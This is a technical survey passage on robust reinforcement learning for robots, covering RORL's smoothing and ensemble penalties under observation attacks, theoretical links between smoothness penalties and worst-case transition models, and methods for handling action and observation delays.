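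The scores are also early evidence of what smoothing contributes. On the half-cheetah, Yang and colleagues turned the disagreement penalty off because the minimum over ten critics was already pessimistic enough. RORL was then just SAC with ten critics and the two smoothing losses, and it averaged 74.0, against 73.8 for SAC without those losses. On the other two robots the penalty was on, and RORL averaged 92, against 39 for SAC with ten critics, which failed almost completely on several of these datasets, scoring about 1.

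RORL was less consistent on other tasks. It had one of the two highest scores on 6 of 12 datasets for a simulated robotic hand. On expert data for moving a ball with the hand, however, it scored only 48, while imitating the recorded actions scored 101. In mazes where an ant-like robot earns a reward only at the goal, RORL averaged 65.1 and IQL 63.0. Yang and colleagues left out Q smoothing for the mazes and changed how RORL computes its targets. Even so, RORL scored 16 in one of the large mazes, where IQL scored 40.

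### Performance under attack

For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues retrained the policies with larger radii, between 0.01 and 0.07, on data from partly trained policies for each of the three robots. They perturbed the observations by up to 0.3 on the normalised scale. The five attacks were random noise and two versions each of the MAD attack and the critic attack. In one version the attacker took the best of 50 random states, and in the other it ran a gradient search from 20 starting points. The table gives the average score over all attack sizes, first for all five attacks together and then for the critic attack with gradient search, which did the most damage to RORL.

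| Robot | Attacks | RORL | EDAC, ten critics | SAC, ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | All five | 43.6 | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Half-cheetah | Critic, gradient search | 28.2 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| Walker | All five | 71.2 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| Walker | Critic, gradient search | 43.3 | 35.9 | 18.5 |
| Hopper | All five | 60.7 | 49.9 | 1.0 |
| Hopper | Critic, gradient search | 34.7 | 23.7 | 1.4 |

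RORL was ahead on all three robots, but by only a few points on the half-cheetah. SAC's hopper scores don't measure robustness, because its policy failed even without an attack. Under random noise, RORL had no advantage over EDAC on the walker (94.1 against 95.1) or the half-cheetah (58.6 against 59.2).

Attacks were much more harmful when the attacker searched harder. On the walker, RORL scored 71.0 under the critic attack when the attacker used random draws and 43.3 when it used gradient search. Yang and colleagues did not train adversary networks against the policies, so more harmful attacks may exist.

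The critic-attack results may also understate RORL's lead. Each attacker used the critics of the agent it was attacking, and a rough Q function can mislead an attacker as well as an agent. When Yang and colleagues gave both attackers the same critics, RORL's lead over EDAC under the largest critic attack on the walker grew from 37 points to 51.

All these tests change only what the policy observes. The simulated robots kept the same masses and friction and carried out every action on time. The results therefore don't show that RORL protects against changed dynamics or delayed actions, although Yang and colleagues mention model mismatch among their reasons for studying robustness. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies RORL as a method for observation errors, and the benchmark comparison below covers its retest of RORL. Under further assumptions, a smoothness penalty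 can also correspond to a worst case over transition models, as the next section explains.

Training RORL took 29.6 seconds per thousand steps on one graphics card, compared with 12.7 for SAC with ten critics, 17.9 for EDAC, 32.4 for CQL and 103 for PBRL. A full run of three million steps therefore takes about 25 hours with RORL and 11 with SAC. PBRL also uses ten critics, but RORL is faster partly because its code runs them in parallel.

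### Which parts of RORL matter

To measure each part's contribution, Yang and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the attacks on the walker.

| Version | Random noise | MAD attack | Critic attack | Critic attack, gradient search | Average of all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Without Q smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
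| Without policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Disagreement penalty in recorded states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
| Without disagreement penalty | 68.4 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

Removing the disagreement penalty lowered RORL's average score by 26 points, compared with 6 for removing policy smoothing and 2.5 for removing Q smoothing. Applying the penalty only in recorded states lowered the score by 19 points, so most of its benefit came from applying it in perturbed states. This supports the argument that smoothing is risky offline unless something keeps the values around the data low. With both smoothing losses but no disagreement penalty, RORL did worse than EDAC, which uses neither smoothing loss and scored 59.7.

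Part of this benefit has little to do with attacks. Removing the penalty also cut the score under random noise from 94 to 68. Random noise does little harm to the full method, so the version without the penalty was probably a worse policy even without noise. But it also lost a larger share of its score under attack. The critic attack with gradient search reduced it to 32% of its random-noise score, compared with 46% for full RORL.

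Policy smoothing mainly helped against the MAD attack, which maximises the same change in the policy that the smoothing loss penalises. Q smoothing made no difference against MAD and helped only against the critic attacks. Its average effect of 2.5 points comes from four training runs on one dataset, so it may be partly chance. Q smoothing does seem to make training more stable when there is no attack.

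The smoothing loss for the critics was also the slowest of the three to compute, mainly because it searches for the worst perturbed state. It needs more memory than policy smoothing because each perturbed state must pass through all ten networks. Yang and colleagues advise users who want to save time or memory to leave this loss out. They caution that the order of importance can vary between tasks, as it does on the half-cheetah, where RORL uses no disagreement penalty.

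Q smoothing had only a small effect, so the experiments give little reason to credit it for RORL's robustness. This does not show that a smooth Q function is useless in general, because the smoothing had a tiny weight and taking the minimum over ten critics may already have had some of the same effect.

### Later methods for offline learning

*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) applies RORL's ensemble penalty and smoothing to agents that first learn from a dataset and then continue learning online. The combination is meant to limit the drop in performance that often occurs when online learning begins.

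Other researchers clean up the observation before it reaches the policy, so the policy itself need not be smooth. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) reconstructs the true state from a disturbed observation using a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. The network is trained on the undisturbed dataset and works with different policies, including RORL's. Users must set the number of denoising steps by hand to match the type and size of the noise, which they may not know in advance.

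Unlike random noise, a constant sensor offset does not average out. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) deals with offsets that change over time. In one of its comparisons, a forecasting model predicts the offset and subtracts it before DMBP removes the remaining noise. Smoothing can only make the policy tolerate an offset, which becomes harder as the offset grows. An accurate forecast removes even a large offset, though a wrong one introduces a new error.

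RORL penalises changes only around recorded states, so the policy can still change abruptly elsewhere. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) instead limits how quickly the policy's output can change anywhere. It applies this limit to behaviour cloning, in which an agent imitates the recorded actions without learning a Q function. Its analysis assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state and action. The ledge breaks this assumption because a small step at the edge changes the next state completely.

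*Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) moves the smoothing from a separate penalty into the critic's target. The method, CSDG, mixes the usual target with a smoothed correction. This correction is also a mixture of two estimates, one closer to the recorded actions and one that reaches further beyond them. Intermediate weights worked best for both mixtures, since too little correction underused the smoothed estimate and too much made the target depend mostly on extrapolation. Of the four methods compared on a hopper dataset, CSDG estimated Q values most accurately.

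Other work addresses errors in the training data, where the policy may see correct observations once it is in use. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs. It looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, on the theory that such solutions depend less on individual bad records. With corrupted observations in the dataset, this raised IQL's score from 21 to 33 on a half-cheetah and from 58 to 73 on a hopper. RIQL, a version of IQL designed for corrupted data, improved only from 30.5 to 30.9 on a walker, far less than the variation between runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, instead repair the dataset with a diffusion model before training. A policy trained by either method can still fail if its sensors become noisy later, because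 neither trains it to tolerate false observations.

Errors in the actions have received less attention. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) argues that offline learning is poorly suited to them because the recorded actions are usually undisturbed, so the dataset doesn't show what happens when a motor executes a different action from the one chosen. Conservative methods, which stay close to the data, can even favour actions that fail badly when slightly altered. To address this, the paper's method continues training online while an adversary disturbs the executed actions, which requires a simulator or a robot that can safely make mistakes.

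## When a smoothness penalty amounts to a worst case over models

RORL's tests don't show whether smoothing also protects against changed dynamics, but in theory it can. If the policy's true value function gives nearby states similar values, an adversary that can only shift the next state slightly can't reduce the expected return much. A smoothing loss, however, acts on a network's estimate of that function.

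### From smoothness to a guarantee

Suppose a fixed policy's value function V under the nominal model is *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius e around each row of the nominal transition matrix, the adversary can move probability by an average distance of at most e, which lowers the expected next value by at most Le.

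Let D be the largest loss of value in any state when a model from this set replaces the nominal one. The worse distribution of next states costs at most γLe, and facing the changed model from the next state onwards costs at most γD. So D is at most γLe + γD, which gives

D ≤ γLe/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, L = 2 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.98. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the bound is useful. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) proves the same inequality for the difference between the optimal values of two models.

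Maximising the nominal return minus γLe/(1 − γ) therefore maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return. This objective is more cautious than max-min because L is the steepest slope anywhere, including in states the policy rarely visits.

L can also be infinite. Zhou and colleagues list the usual conditions for a smooth optimal value function. The reward must change by at most some c per unit of distance, and the next-state distributions of two states must be at most K times as far apart as the states themselves. If γK is below 1, the slope of the value function is at most c/(1 − γK). At γ = 0.99, γK stays below 1 only if nearby states move apart by less than about 1% per step, and a pole tipping over can easily exceed that.

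### What a smooth critic can hide

Suppose a robot stands 1 cm from a ledge, where its true value is 50, and the value past the edge is zero. The true slope is then at least 5,000 per metre, so for e = 1 cm the bound is 4,950, which is too large to be useful. As the last section explained, smoothing can hide the cliff if the dataset contains no falls. If smoothing held the critic's slope to 2 per metre, the formula would give a maximum loss of 1.98, even though the adversary can push the robot over the edge on the first step.

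Solving the max-min problem also produces a kind of smoothing, but only downwards. For a Wasserstein ball of radius e, the dual formula is

worst-case next value = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ Σ p̂(s′) V_λ(s′) − λe ],

where V_λ(s′) = min over states y of [ V(y) + λ × distance from s′ to y ].

V_λ is the highest function that never exceeds V and never has a slope above λ. Near the ledge, it replaces the sudden drop in value with a ramp on the safe side, so the value falls as the robot approaches the edge and stays at zero beyond it. A smoothing loss can instead create the ramp by raising the values past the edge. If the slope of V is already at most L, setting λ = L leaves V unchanged, and the formula gives the loss of Le used above.

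Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, proved that this downward smoothing makes the max-min value function Lipschitz when the rewards and transitions are, even if the ordinary value function is not. In their example, a position x between 0 and 1 doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and the agent earns nothing while x is below one half. With a suitable reward and a discount factor of 0.71, the ordinary value is √x, whose slope is infinite at zero. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the adversary can send the process to zero from any x up to 0.005, so the max-min value is constant there.

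The limit that Wasserstein balls place on the value function's slope is proportional to 1/e, where e is the radius, so it is weak when the radius is very small. KL balls impose no such limit in this example because the transitions are deterministic. Under these conditions, Wasserstein robustness implies a smooth value function, but a smooth critic doesn't imply robustness.

### Disturbing the next state

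Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, build the worst case into the training target. They reason that any disturbance of the dynamics eventually acts by changing future states, so an algorithm can disturb those states directly. Designers then need neither a list of doubtful parameters nor a simulator that they can alter. The method, SCPO, uses the update

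Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over s′ in B(s̃) of V(s′) ].

Here s̃ is the next state drawn from the nominal model, V(s′) is the average Q value of the policy's actions in s′, and B(s̃) contains every state in which each input differs from its value in s̃ by at most ε. This disturbance moves the robot itself, unlike a false observation, so the policy sees s′ and the process continues from there.

This update is an exact worst case over models in which every possible next state may shift by up to ε per input. A Wasserstein ball limits only the average shift, so if the limit is 1 cm and the ledge is 1 m away, the adversary can send the robot to the edge one time in a hundred. With the same limit, SCPO's adversary can never move the robot more than 1 cm in a step. Kuang and colleagues note that their objective matches the Wasserstein one if only deterministic transitions are considered, but not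 in general.

Searching B(s̃) for every sample would be slow, so they replace V with its tangent at s̃. The minimum then becomes

V(s̃) − ε × (sum of the absolute slopes of V at s̃, one for each input).

This penalty lowers the target where the value function is steep, and the policy learns to prefer states where small shifts change the value less. RORL's smoothing loss instead flattens the critic. At ε = 0.005, a state with a value of 60 and slopes that add up to 200 counts as 59. Because the penalty relies on the tangent, it can miss a nearby cliff. If the value is constant up to the edge, the slope 1 cm away is zero and so is the penalty.

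Kuang and colleagues added the penalty to both the critic's target and the policy's objective in SAC. They chose ε = 0.005 on a simulated hopper and used it for all tasks, with five training runs each. When they changed masses and friction after training, their policies were more robust than SAC's. In most tasks, these policies also got higher returns than SAC trained with Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic adversary. In the unchanged simulator, the policies did about as well as SAC, while training with the adversary lowered returns on several tasks. Setting ε to 0.01 or more could hurt performance even without changes to the simulator.

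In a comparison with domain randomisation, agents trained with random masses did poorly when the friction changed, and vice versa, while agents trained with SCPO coped with both changes. The comparison gives SCPO an advantage, because designers who expected both changes could have randomised both mass and friction.

### Penalties with an exact match

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that some penalties are exactly equal to a worst case. Suppose the rewards of the actions in a state are uncertain, and the vector of errors has length at most α. The adversary does the most harm by pointing this vector against the policy's action probabilities. The expected reward then falls by

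α ‖π(· | s)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. With two actions, always choosing the same one costs α and tossing a coin costs 0.71α, so the penalty favours mixing. An agent that maximises the nominal return minus this penalty solves the max-min problem over rewards, but it gets no protection against changed dynamics.

If the transition probabilities in the state also lie in a ball, of radius β, the worst case subtracts a further

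γβ ‖V‖ ‖π(· | s)‖.

This penalty scales with the value function because a wrong transition can lose more return when there is more to lose. The penalty exactly matches the worst case over the ball, but the ball contains rows that are not probability distributions. For example, with a ball of radius 0.071 around the ledge row alone, a valid row can move 0.05 of probability from a safe step to a fall, which cuts the ledge's value from 5.26 to 4.26. The penalty gives 3.94 because it lets the adversary remove 0.071 from the safe step without adding it elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues' penalty on the spread of values avoids this particular problem by requiring each row to sum to 1.

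Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, turned the penalty into a Q-learning algorithm. Their theory of optimal policies limits the radius in two ways. It must be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S) for S states, which is about 0.001 for γ = 0.99 and 100 states. It also can't exceed a minimum over pairs of vectors, a quantity whose meaning they call unclear. This minimum equals the smallest nominal transition probability from the state, so the condition keeps the altered probabilities from becoming negative. It also rules out any positive radius if some next state is impossible. Some next states were impossible in one of their tests, a grid with deterministic moves, but the penalised agent still handled random moves about as well as one that solved the inner minimum.

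The penalty's main advantage is speed. Evaluating a policy on a five-by-five maze took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds when the algorithm solved a minimisation problem at each update. Specialised methods for solving that problem, such as sorting, would narrow the gap. With neural networks on three small control tasks, the penalised agent was about as robust to altered physical parameters as the agent that solved the minimisation problem. Each of its learning steps took roughly a tenth of the time.

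### The entropy bonus

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) asked which worst case SAC guards against by adding a bonus for entropy, or randomness, in its policy.

For rewards there is an exact answer. In a one-step problem with reward r(a), let the adversary choose any reward r̃ with

Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ exp(c), summed over actions.

The worst-case expected reward is then the nominal expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus c. The constant c doesn't affect the choice of policy, so maximising reward plus entropy solves the max-min problem for every c. Suppose two actions have nominal rewards of 2 and 1, and c = 1. Always taking the better action guarantees an expected reward of 1, while taking it 73% of the time guarantees 1.31. In a task with several steps, the constraint applies to an average over the states the policy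 visits, so the set of allowed rewards depends on the policy.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse, that for any set of rewards, the maximum-entropy policy for some reward is also the max-min policy for the set. But the proof constructs that reward from the max-min policy, so finding it this way requires solving the robust problem first.

For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine proved only a lower bound, and it requires a different reward. To be robust for a positive reward r over episodes of T steps, the agent must train on

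(1/T) ln r(s, a) + entropy of the next state.

The entropy of the next state must be finite, and computing it requires knowledge of the dynamics unless the noise is the same everywhere. The adversary may choose any transition model P̃ for which the average over the policy's runs of

Σ over steps of ln [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) / P̃(s′ | s, a) ]

stays within a budget, where the inner sum runs over all actions and next states. With finitely many actions, the budget is at least the total entropy of the policy's actions over an episode, so a larger entropy bonus tends to enlarge the set.

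This measure of distance is unusual because it can count a more dangerous model as closer than the nominal model itself. For the ledge row alone, the logarithm is 0.69 for the nominal model and 0.49 for the model in which the chance of a safe step is only 0.8. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method may not be robust over KL balls or the sets used in H-infinity control. Derman and colleagues describe the link to uncertain transitions as weak.

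The ordinary entropy bonus, without the altered reward, can change the policy for reasons unrelated to the danger. In the ledge example with a bonus weight of 1, if a fallen robot earns no bonus, the agent chooses the floor 57% of the time, partly because avoiding a fall lets it keep earning the bonus. If a fallen robot can still earn the bonus by choosing between two useless actions, the figure drops to 46%, even though the risk of a fall and the ordinary rewards are the same.

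The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Agents trained with a large entropy bonus were at least competitive with Tessler and colleagues' adversarial methods when masses changed. In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the worst shift of the hole for each trained policy. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, only the agent trained with the bonus succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard agent always took the same one. This variety is a different source of robustness from smoothness. In a test with sudden disturbances, only the largest bonus protected against big ones.

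### Which penalties have a matching set

| Penalty or constraint | Worst case it matches | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the policy's probability vector | Rewards in a ball | Exact |
| The same, times the length of the value function | Transition rows in a ball, including invalid ones | Exact |
| Spread of the values | Rows in a norm ball that sum to 1 but may contain negative entries | Exact |
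| SCPO's minimum over nearby next states | Models that shift each landing point by at most ε per input | Exact |
| SCPO's slope penalty | The same models | Approximate, for small ε |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards in an exponential set | Exact up to a constant |
| Entropy bonus with an altered reward | Transition models within a budget | Lower bound |
| Limit on the slope of the true value function | Wasserstein ball | Lower bound |
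| RORL's full loss | None proved | None |

RORL's loss doesn't fit any of these results. Its Q smoothing penalises squared differences between estimates, whereas SCPO subtracts a worst-case loss from the target. RORL's disagreement penalty compares ten critics trained on the same records, and these critics do not correspond to ten transition models. The theorem by Yang and colleagues concerns the return on the nominal model and doesn't involve an uncertainty set.

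RORL's policy smoothing has the most plausible connection to a worst case over models. If a policy changes abruptly between neighbouring states, its true value can jump even when the rewards and dynamics are smooth. Smoothing the policy removes one cause of a large L, although the dynamics can still make the value function steep. Smoothing the critic changes L only through its effect on the policy.

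## Action delay

The guarantees in the last section assume that the robot carries out each action in the state for which the policy chose it, but real machines often act late. For example, with the slow planner by Herremans and colleagues, each command to a real hopper would arrive about 12 steps after the observation it was based on.

### Kinds of delay

With an *action delay* of k steps, an action chosen at step t takes effect at step t + k. With an *observation delay* of k steps, the action takes effect at once, but the agent bases it on the state from k steps ago. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, calculate the total delay by adding the times taken to deliver the observation, compute the action and apply it, then rounding up to a whole number of steps.

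The delay is *constant* if it is the same at every step and *random* if it varies. It is *unobserved* if the agent chooses an action without knowing when it will take effect. Action delays are usually unobserved because they can depend on events after the agent has sent the command, such as network congestion.

Constant action and observation delays are equivalent and add up, a result that *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) credits to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. A robot that sees two steps late and acts three steps late therefore faces the same problem as one that sees immediately and acts five steps late. The two kinds of delay can differ when observations arrive late but rewards arrive immediately, because the rewards then give some information about the current state. For random delays, researchers have proved the equivalence only in special cases.

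### Why the current state is not enough

Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes the transition probabilities under a constant action delay as

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ₋ₖ),

so the next state depends on an action from k steps ago and not on the one the agent is choosing now.

Suppose a robot tries to stop at position 0 on a line, and each action moves it by a chosen distance. Without delay, the policy a = −x gets it there in one step. With a delay of one step, the position follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ₋₁. If the robot starts at 1 with no move pending, it cycles through the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. The policy chooses not to move whenever the robot is at 0, but the pending move takes it to −1 after one visit and to 1 after the next. No transition model of the form P(s′ | s, a) can describe this if the state s is only the position, because the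 next position also depends on the pending move.

### Adding the pending actions to the state

The standard solution is to replace the state with the *augmented state*

(sₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁).

At each step, the oldest pending action takes effect and the newly chosen one joins the end of the list. The result is an ordinary MDP, so the Bellman equation applies again. In the example, the agent can now predict that it will be at xₜ + aₜ₋₁ when its next move takes effect. The policy aₜ = −(xₜ + aₜ₋₁) brings it to 0 in two steps and keeps it there.

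With S states, A actions and a delay of k steps, there are S × Aᵏ augmented states. A problem with 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 3 has 100 × 4³ = 6,400 of them, and its Q table has 25,600 entries instead of 400. A delay of 10 gives about 105 million augmented states. The transition model does not grow, because the next state still depends only on the current state and the oldest pending action. With a delay of 3, designers who estimate the model from data therefore still need only 400 rows, but they must plan over 6,400 augmented states.

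A neural network's input grows by one action per step of delay. A simulated humanoid with 67 observed values and 21 motor commands needs 63 more inputs at a delay of 3. Alves Neto notes that larger inputs can slow learning. One alternative is a recurrent network, which learns a summary of past observations and actions.

The best policy for the augmented problem may achieve a lower return than an agent without delay. Liotet proves that the best attainable return falls as the delay grows. The loss comes from random transitions during the delay. If transitions are deterministic, the agent can compute exactly the state in which its action will take effect, so the delay reduces the return only in the first k steps, when the robot carries out commands that the agent did not choose.

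### Delay as an uncertainty set

Designers could instead leave the pending actions out of the state and treat the delay as uncertainty about the transitions. In state s, the next state follows P(s′ | s, b), where b is the action chosen k steps earlier. A rectangular uncertainty set that covers the delay must contain the row P(· | s, b) for every b the policy might have chosen, and it lets the adversary pick the worst row at each visit.

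If b could be any action, the agent's current action would not affect the set. When rewards also depend on the executed action, every policy's worst-case return would then equal the return of the worst policy for the problem without delay. In the example, the adversary would move the robot further from 0 at every step. Under a real one-step delay, the agent chose the pending move itself and can take it into account.

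Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic adversary, which replaces the agent's action with probability α, produces this set when α = 1. A smaller α can cover commands that are only occasionally late.

A set indexed by the length of the delay is far less pessimistic. If the delay is at most m steps, a buffer on the robot can hold each action until exactly m steps after the observation it was based on, so every delay becomes m. The best augmented policy for a constant delay of m then guarantees its return whatever the actual delays are. No policy can guarantee more, because the set includes a constant delay of m.

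Buffering therefore solves the max-min problem over delays exactly, but it has the usual drawback of worst-case solutions. Wikman and colleagues object that every action must wait for the longest possible delay, even if most delays are short. Designers also need to know m in advance.

### Could a smooth policy help?

A smooth policy might tolerate delay without any knowledge of it. If the state changes little from step to step and the policy chooses similar actions in similar states, an action from k steps ago will be close to the one the policy would choose now. Suppose the state moves by at most v per step and the policy's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The late action is then off by at most kLv. If the policy's true Q function changes by at most M per unit of change in the action, the delay lowers the return by at most

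kLvM/(1 − γ).

The adversary in the corresponding uncertainty set can no longer substitute any action it likes, only one within kLv of the agent's choice.

In the example, a policy that corrects half the distance, a = −x/2, is slower than a = −x when there is no delay. With a one-step delay, it takes the robot through positions 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, and the robot eventually settles at 0 instead of moving back and forth for ever.

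The argument fails when a task needs a strong response. Suppose the robot's distance from 0 doubles at every step before the pending move is added, so that xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + aₜ₋₁. No policy of the form −cx can bring the robot to rest at 0. The correction is too weak when c ≤ 1, and larger values of c make the robot swing back and forth across 0 by growing amounts. The policy aₜ = −2(2xₜ + aₜ₋₁), which takes the pending move into account, brings the robot to rest at 0 in two steps.

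The bound also requires a smooth Q function. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a sufficient condition, γK(1 + L) < 1, where K limits the distance between next states relative to the distance between the state-action pairs that led to them, and L limits how much the policy changes with the state. At γ = 0.99 and K = 1, L would have to be below about 0.01, so the policy could hardly react to the state. A Q function can be smooth without meeting this condition, but designers cannot assume that it is.

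Liotet proves a related bound for a policy that does see the pending actions and imitates an expert trained without delay. With perfect imitation, its return falls short of the expert's by at most

√2 × LMu/(1 − γ),

where L and M now describe the expert and u is the average standard deviation of the present state, given everything the agent can know. In a problem constructed for the proof, every delayed policy loses at least 56% of this amount. A smoother expert is therefore easier to imitate under delay, though it may earn less to begin with.

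RORL smooths the policy in every direction around a state, but for delay only the direction in which the state moves matters. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises the squared difference between the policy's actions in consecutive states, and gradually increases the penalty during training. On a simulated ant, this cut SAC's score for rapid changes in its actions from 2.29 to 0.56 and raised its return from 3656 to 4251. The experiments cover oscillation and observation noise but not delay.

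RORL's original tests did not include delay either, so the claim that it helps here rests on reasoning alone. The closest thing to a direct test is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, covered in the next section, which treats latency as a separate kind of shift and includes RORL in its library.

### Methods built for delay

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) presents DIDA, the method behind Liotet's bound. DIDA starts from an expert policy trained without delay. It uses recorded runs, which contain both the true state at each step and what a delayed agent would have known. The delayed policy sees only an old state and the pending actions, and DIDA trains it to choose the action the expert would take in the true current state. As training continues, the delayed policy collects more of the data itself, so it also learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to.

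The offline method in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* also constructs delayed examples from data recorded without delay. Data from a robot that acts without delay can therefore be used to train a policy for a robot with delayed actions, without new interaction.

These methods assume a constant delay or treat a varying one as constant. Wikman and colleagues handle unobserved random delays by having the agent send a table of actions to a buffer on the robot, with one row for each of several possible arrival times. If the table arrives i steps after the observation, the robot starts at the first action in row i and continues along the row until a newer table arrives. For example, if a table based on the observation at step 17 arrives at step 20, the robot executes the first action in the third row. If no newer table has arrived by step 22, it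 executes the third action in that row. The robot discards tables that arrive out of order or too late for any row.

The agent does not know which of its earlier tables have arrived, so it cannot be sure which actions the robot will execute before the new table arrives. The learning algorithm, ACDA, estimates these actions as if delays will resemble recent ones. Wikman and colleagues tested it on simulated walking robots with both artificial random delays and delays recorded on a WiFi network. Its average return was higher than that of earlier methods on every benchmark except one, where it was within a standard deviation of the best method for constant delays. The WiFi delays were correlated over time, which suits ACDA's method of estimation. Its estimates would be less reliable if delays changed suddenly and were unrelated to recent ones.

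When observation delays are random, observations can arrive out of order. This does little harm if each observation shows the full state, because the agent can use the newest and ignore the rest. But a single camera frame shows a robot's position and not its speed, so an older frame that arrives late can still help the agent estimate speed.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a *world model*, a network that predicts how a compact summary of the state will change. The agent goes back to the first missing observation and runs the model forward to the present. It corrects the summary at each step whose observation has arrived and relies on the model's prediction at the others. When a late observation arrives, the agent repeats the calculation. Added to Dreamer, an algorithm that trains policies inside a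 world model, this method outperformed earlier methods for delayed problems. After training with a wide range of delays, it did better when the test delays were shorter and only slightly worse when they were longer. This is some evidence of robustness to changes in the delay, but only for delayed observations.

Large robot policies also cause delays. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, can take from 0.1 to more than 0.3 seconds to compute their next actions. To avoid pauses, the robot carries out one batch of actions while the model computes the next. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, improve such a model by using reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses the noise from which the large model generates its actions. In their method, ARLI, the small network receives the state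 at the start of the computation, the actions the robot will execute in the meantime, and a newer observation taken partway through. The first two inputs form an augmented state, and the third shortens the delay for part of the decision.

On a two-armed robot with a delay of 10 steps, or a sixth of a second, ARLI raised the success rate from about 40% to nearly 100% on three tasks within 100 to 125 episodes. Versions without the extra inputs struggled to reach 80% on two of the tasks in the same time. Leaving out the newer observation made little difference when the robot inserted a connector or put a shoe in a bag, but it prevented reliable success when the robot had to pick up and position a bag. The reported rates are averages over only ten episodes, and ten successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The robot trained with the same delay used in the evaluation, so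 the results don't show how ARLI would perform with an unexpected one.

### Noise and delay together

An agent with delay has to predict the present state from old information, and random disturbances that add up during the delay make that prediction unreliable. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm to a robot's position, the standard deviation after six steps is about 2.4 cm, and no policy can remove that uncertainty.

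An error in the last observation can also grow during the delay. In the example where the distance doubles, a sensor error of 1 cm leaves the robot 2 cm from its target without a delay and 4 cm away with a one-step delay. The policy that compensates for the delay multiplies the observed position by 4 instead of 2, whereas a policy that tolerates noise should react less to each observation. Averaging several observations reduces the noise but relies on even older information.

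In early experiments, standard algorithms coped badly with delays combined with other disturbances. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated tasks with delays of up to 20 steps. Returns fell as the delay grew, and the pattern was similar for action and observation delays. They then combined delays with other disturbances at three levels of difficulty. The table gives D4PG's average returns.

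| Setting | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The easy setting delayed both actions and observations by three steps and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. It also included late rewards, sensors that froze or dropped out, altered physical parameters and irrelevant inputs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that returns stayed close to the optimum when they applied each of these disturbances alone.

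The combined test applied every disturbance at once, so it does not show how much of the drop came from noise and delay together. Part of the drop may reflect a longer delay. Constant action and observation delays add up, so the easy setting had a total delay of six steps, twice as long as in either separate test. D4PG and DMPO also have no built-in way to handle delay, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent that tracks its pending actions would have performed.

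## How the methods compare on a shared benchmark

Researchers usually test a robust method on the disturbance it is meant to handle. Pinto and colleagues altered masses and friction to test RARL, while Yang and colleagues attacked only RORL's observations. The robots, datasets and disturbance sizes also differ from paper to paper, so the methods can't be ranked by their published scores. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) add that such one-off tests can be narrow or overfitted to the algorithm.

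Gu and colleagues' benchmark has over sixty tasks and can disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment, alone or together. But they ran only four robust algorithms, and not all on the same tasks.

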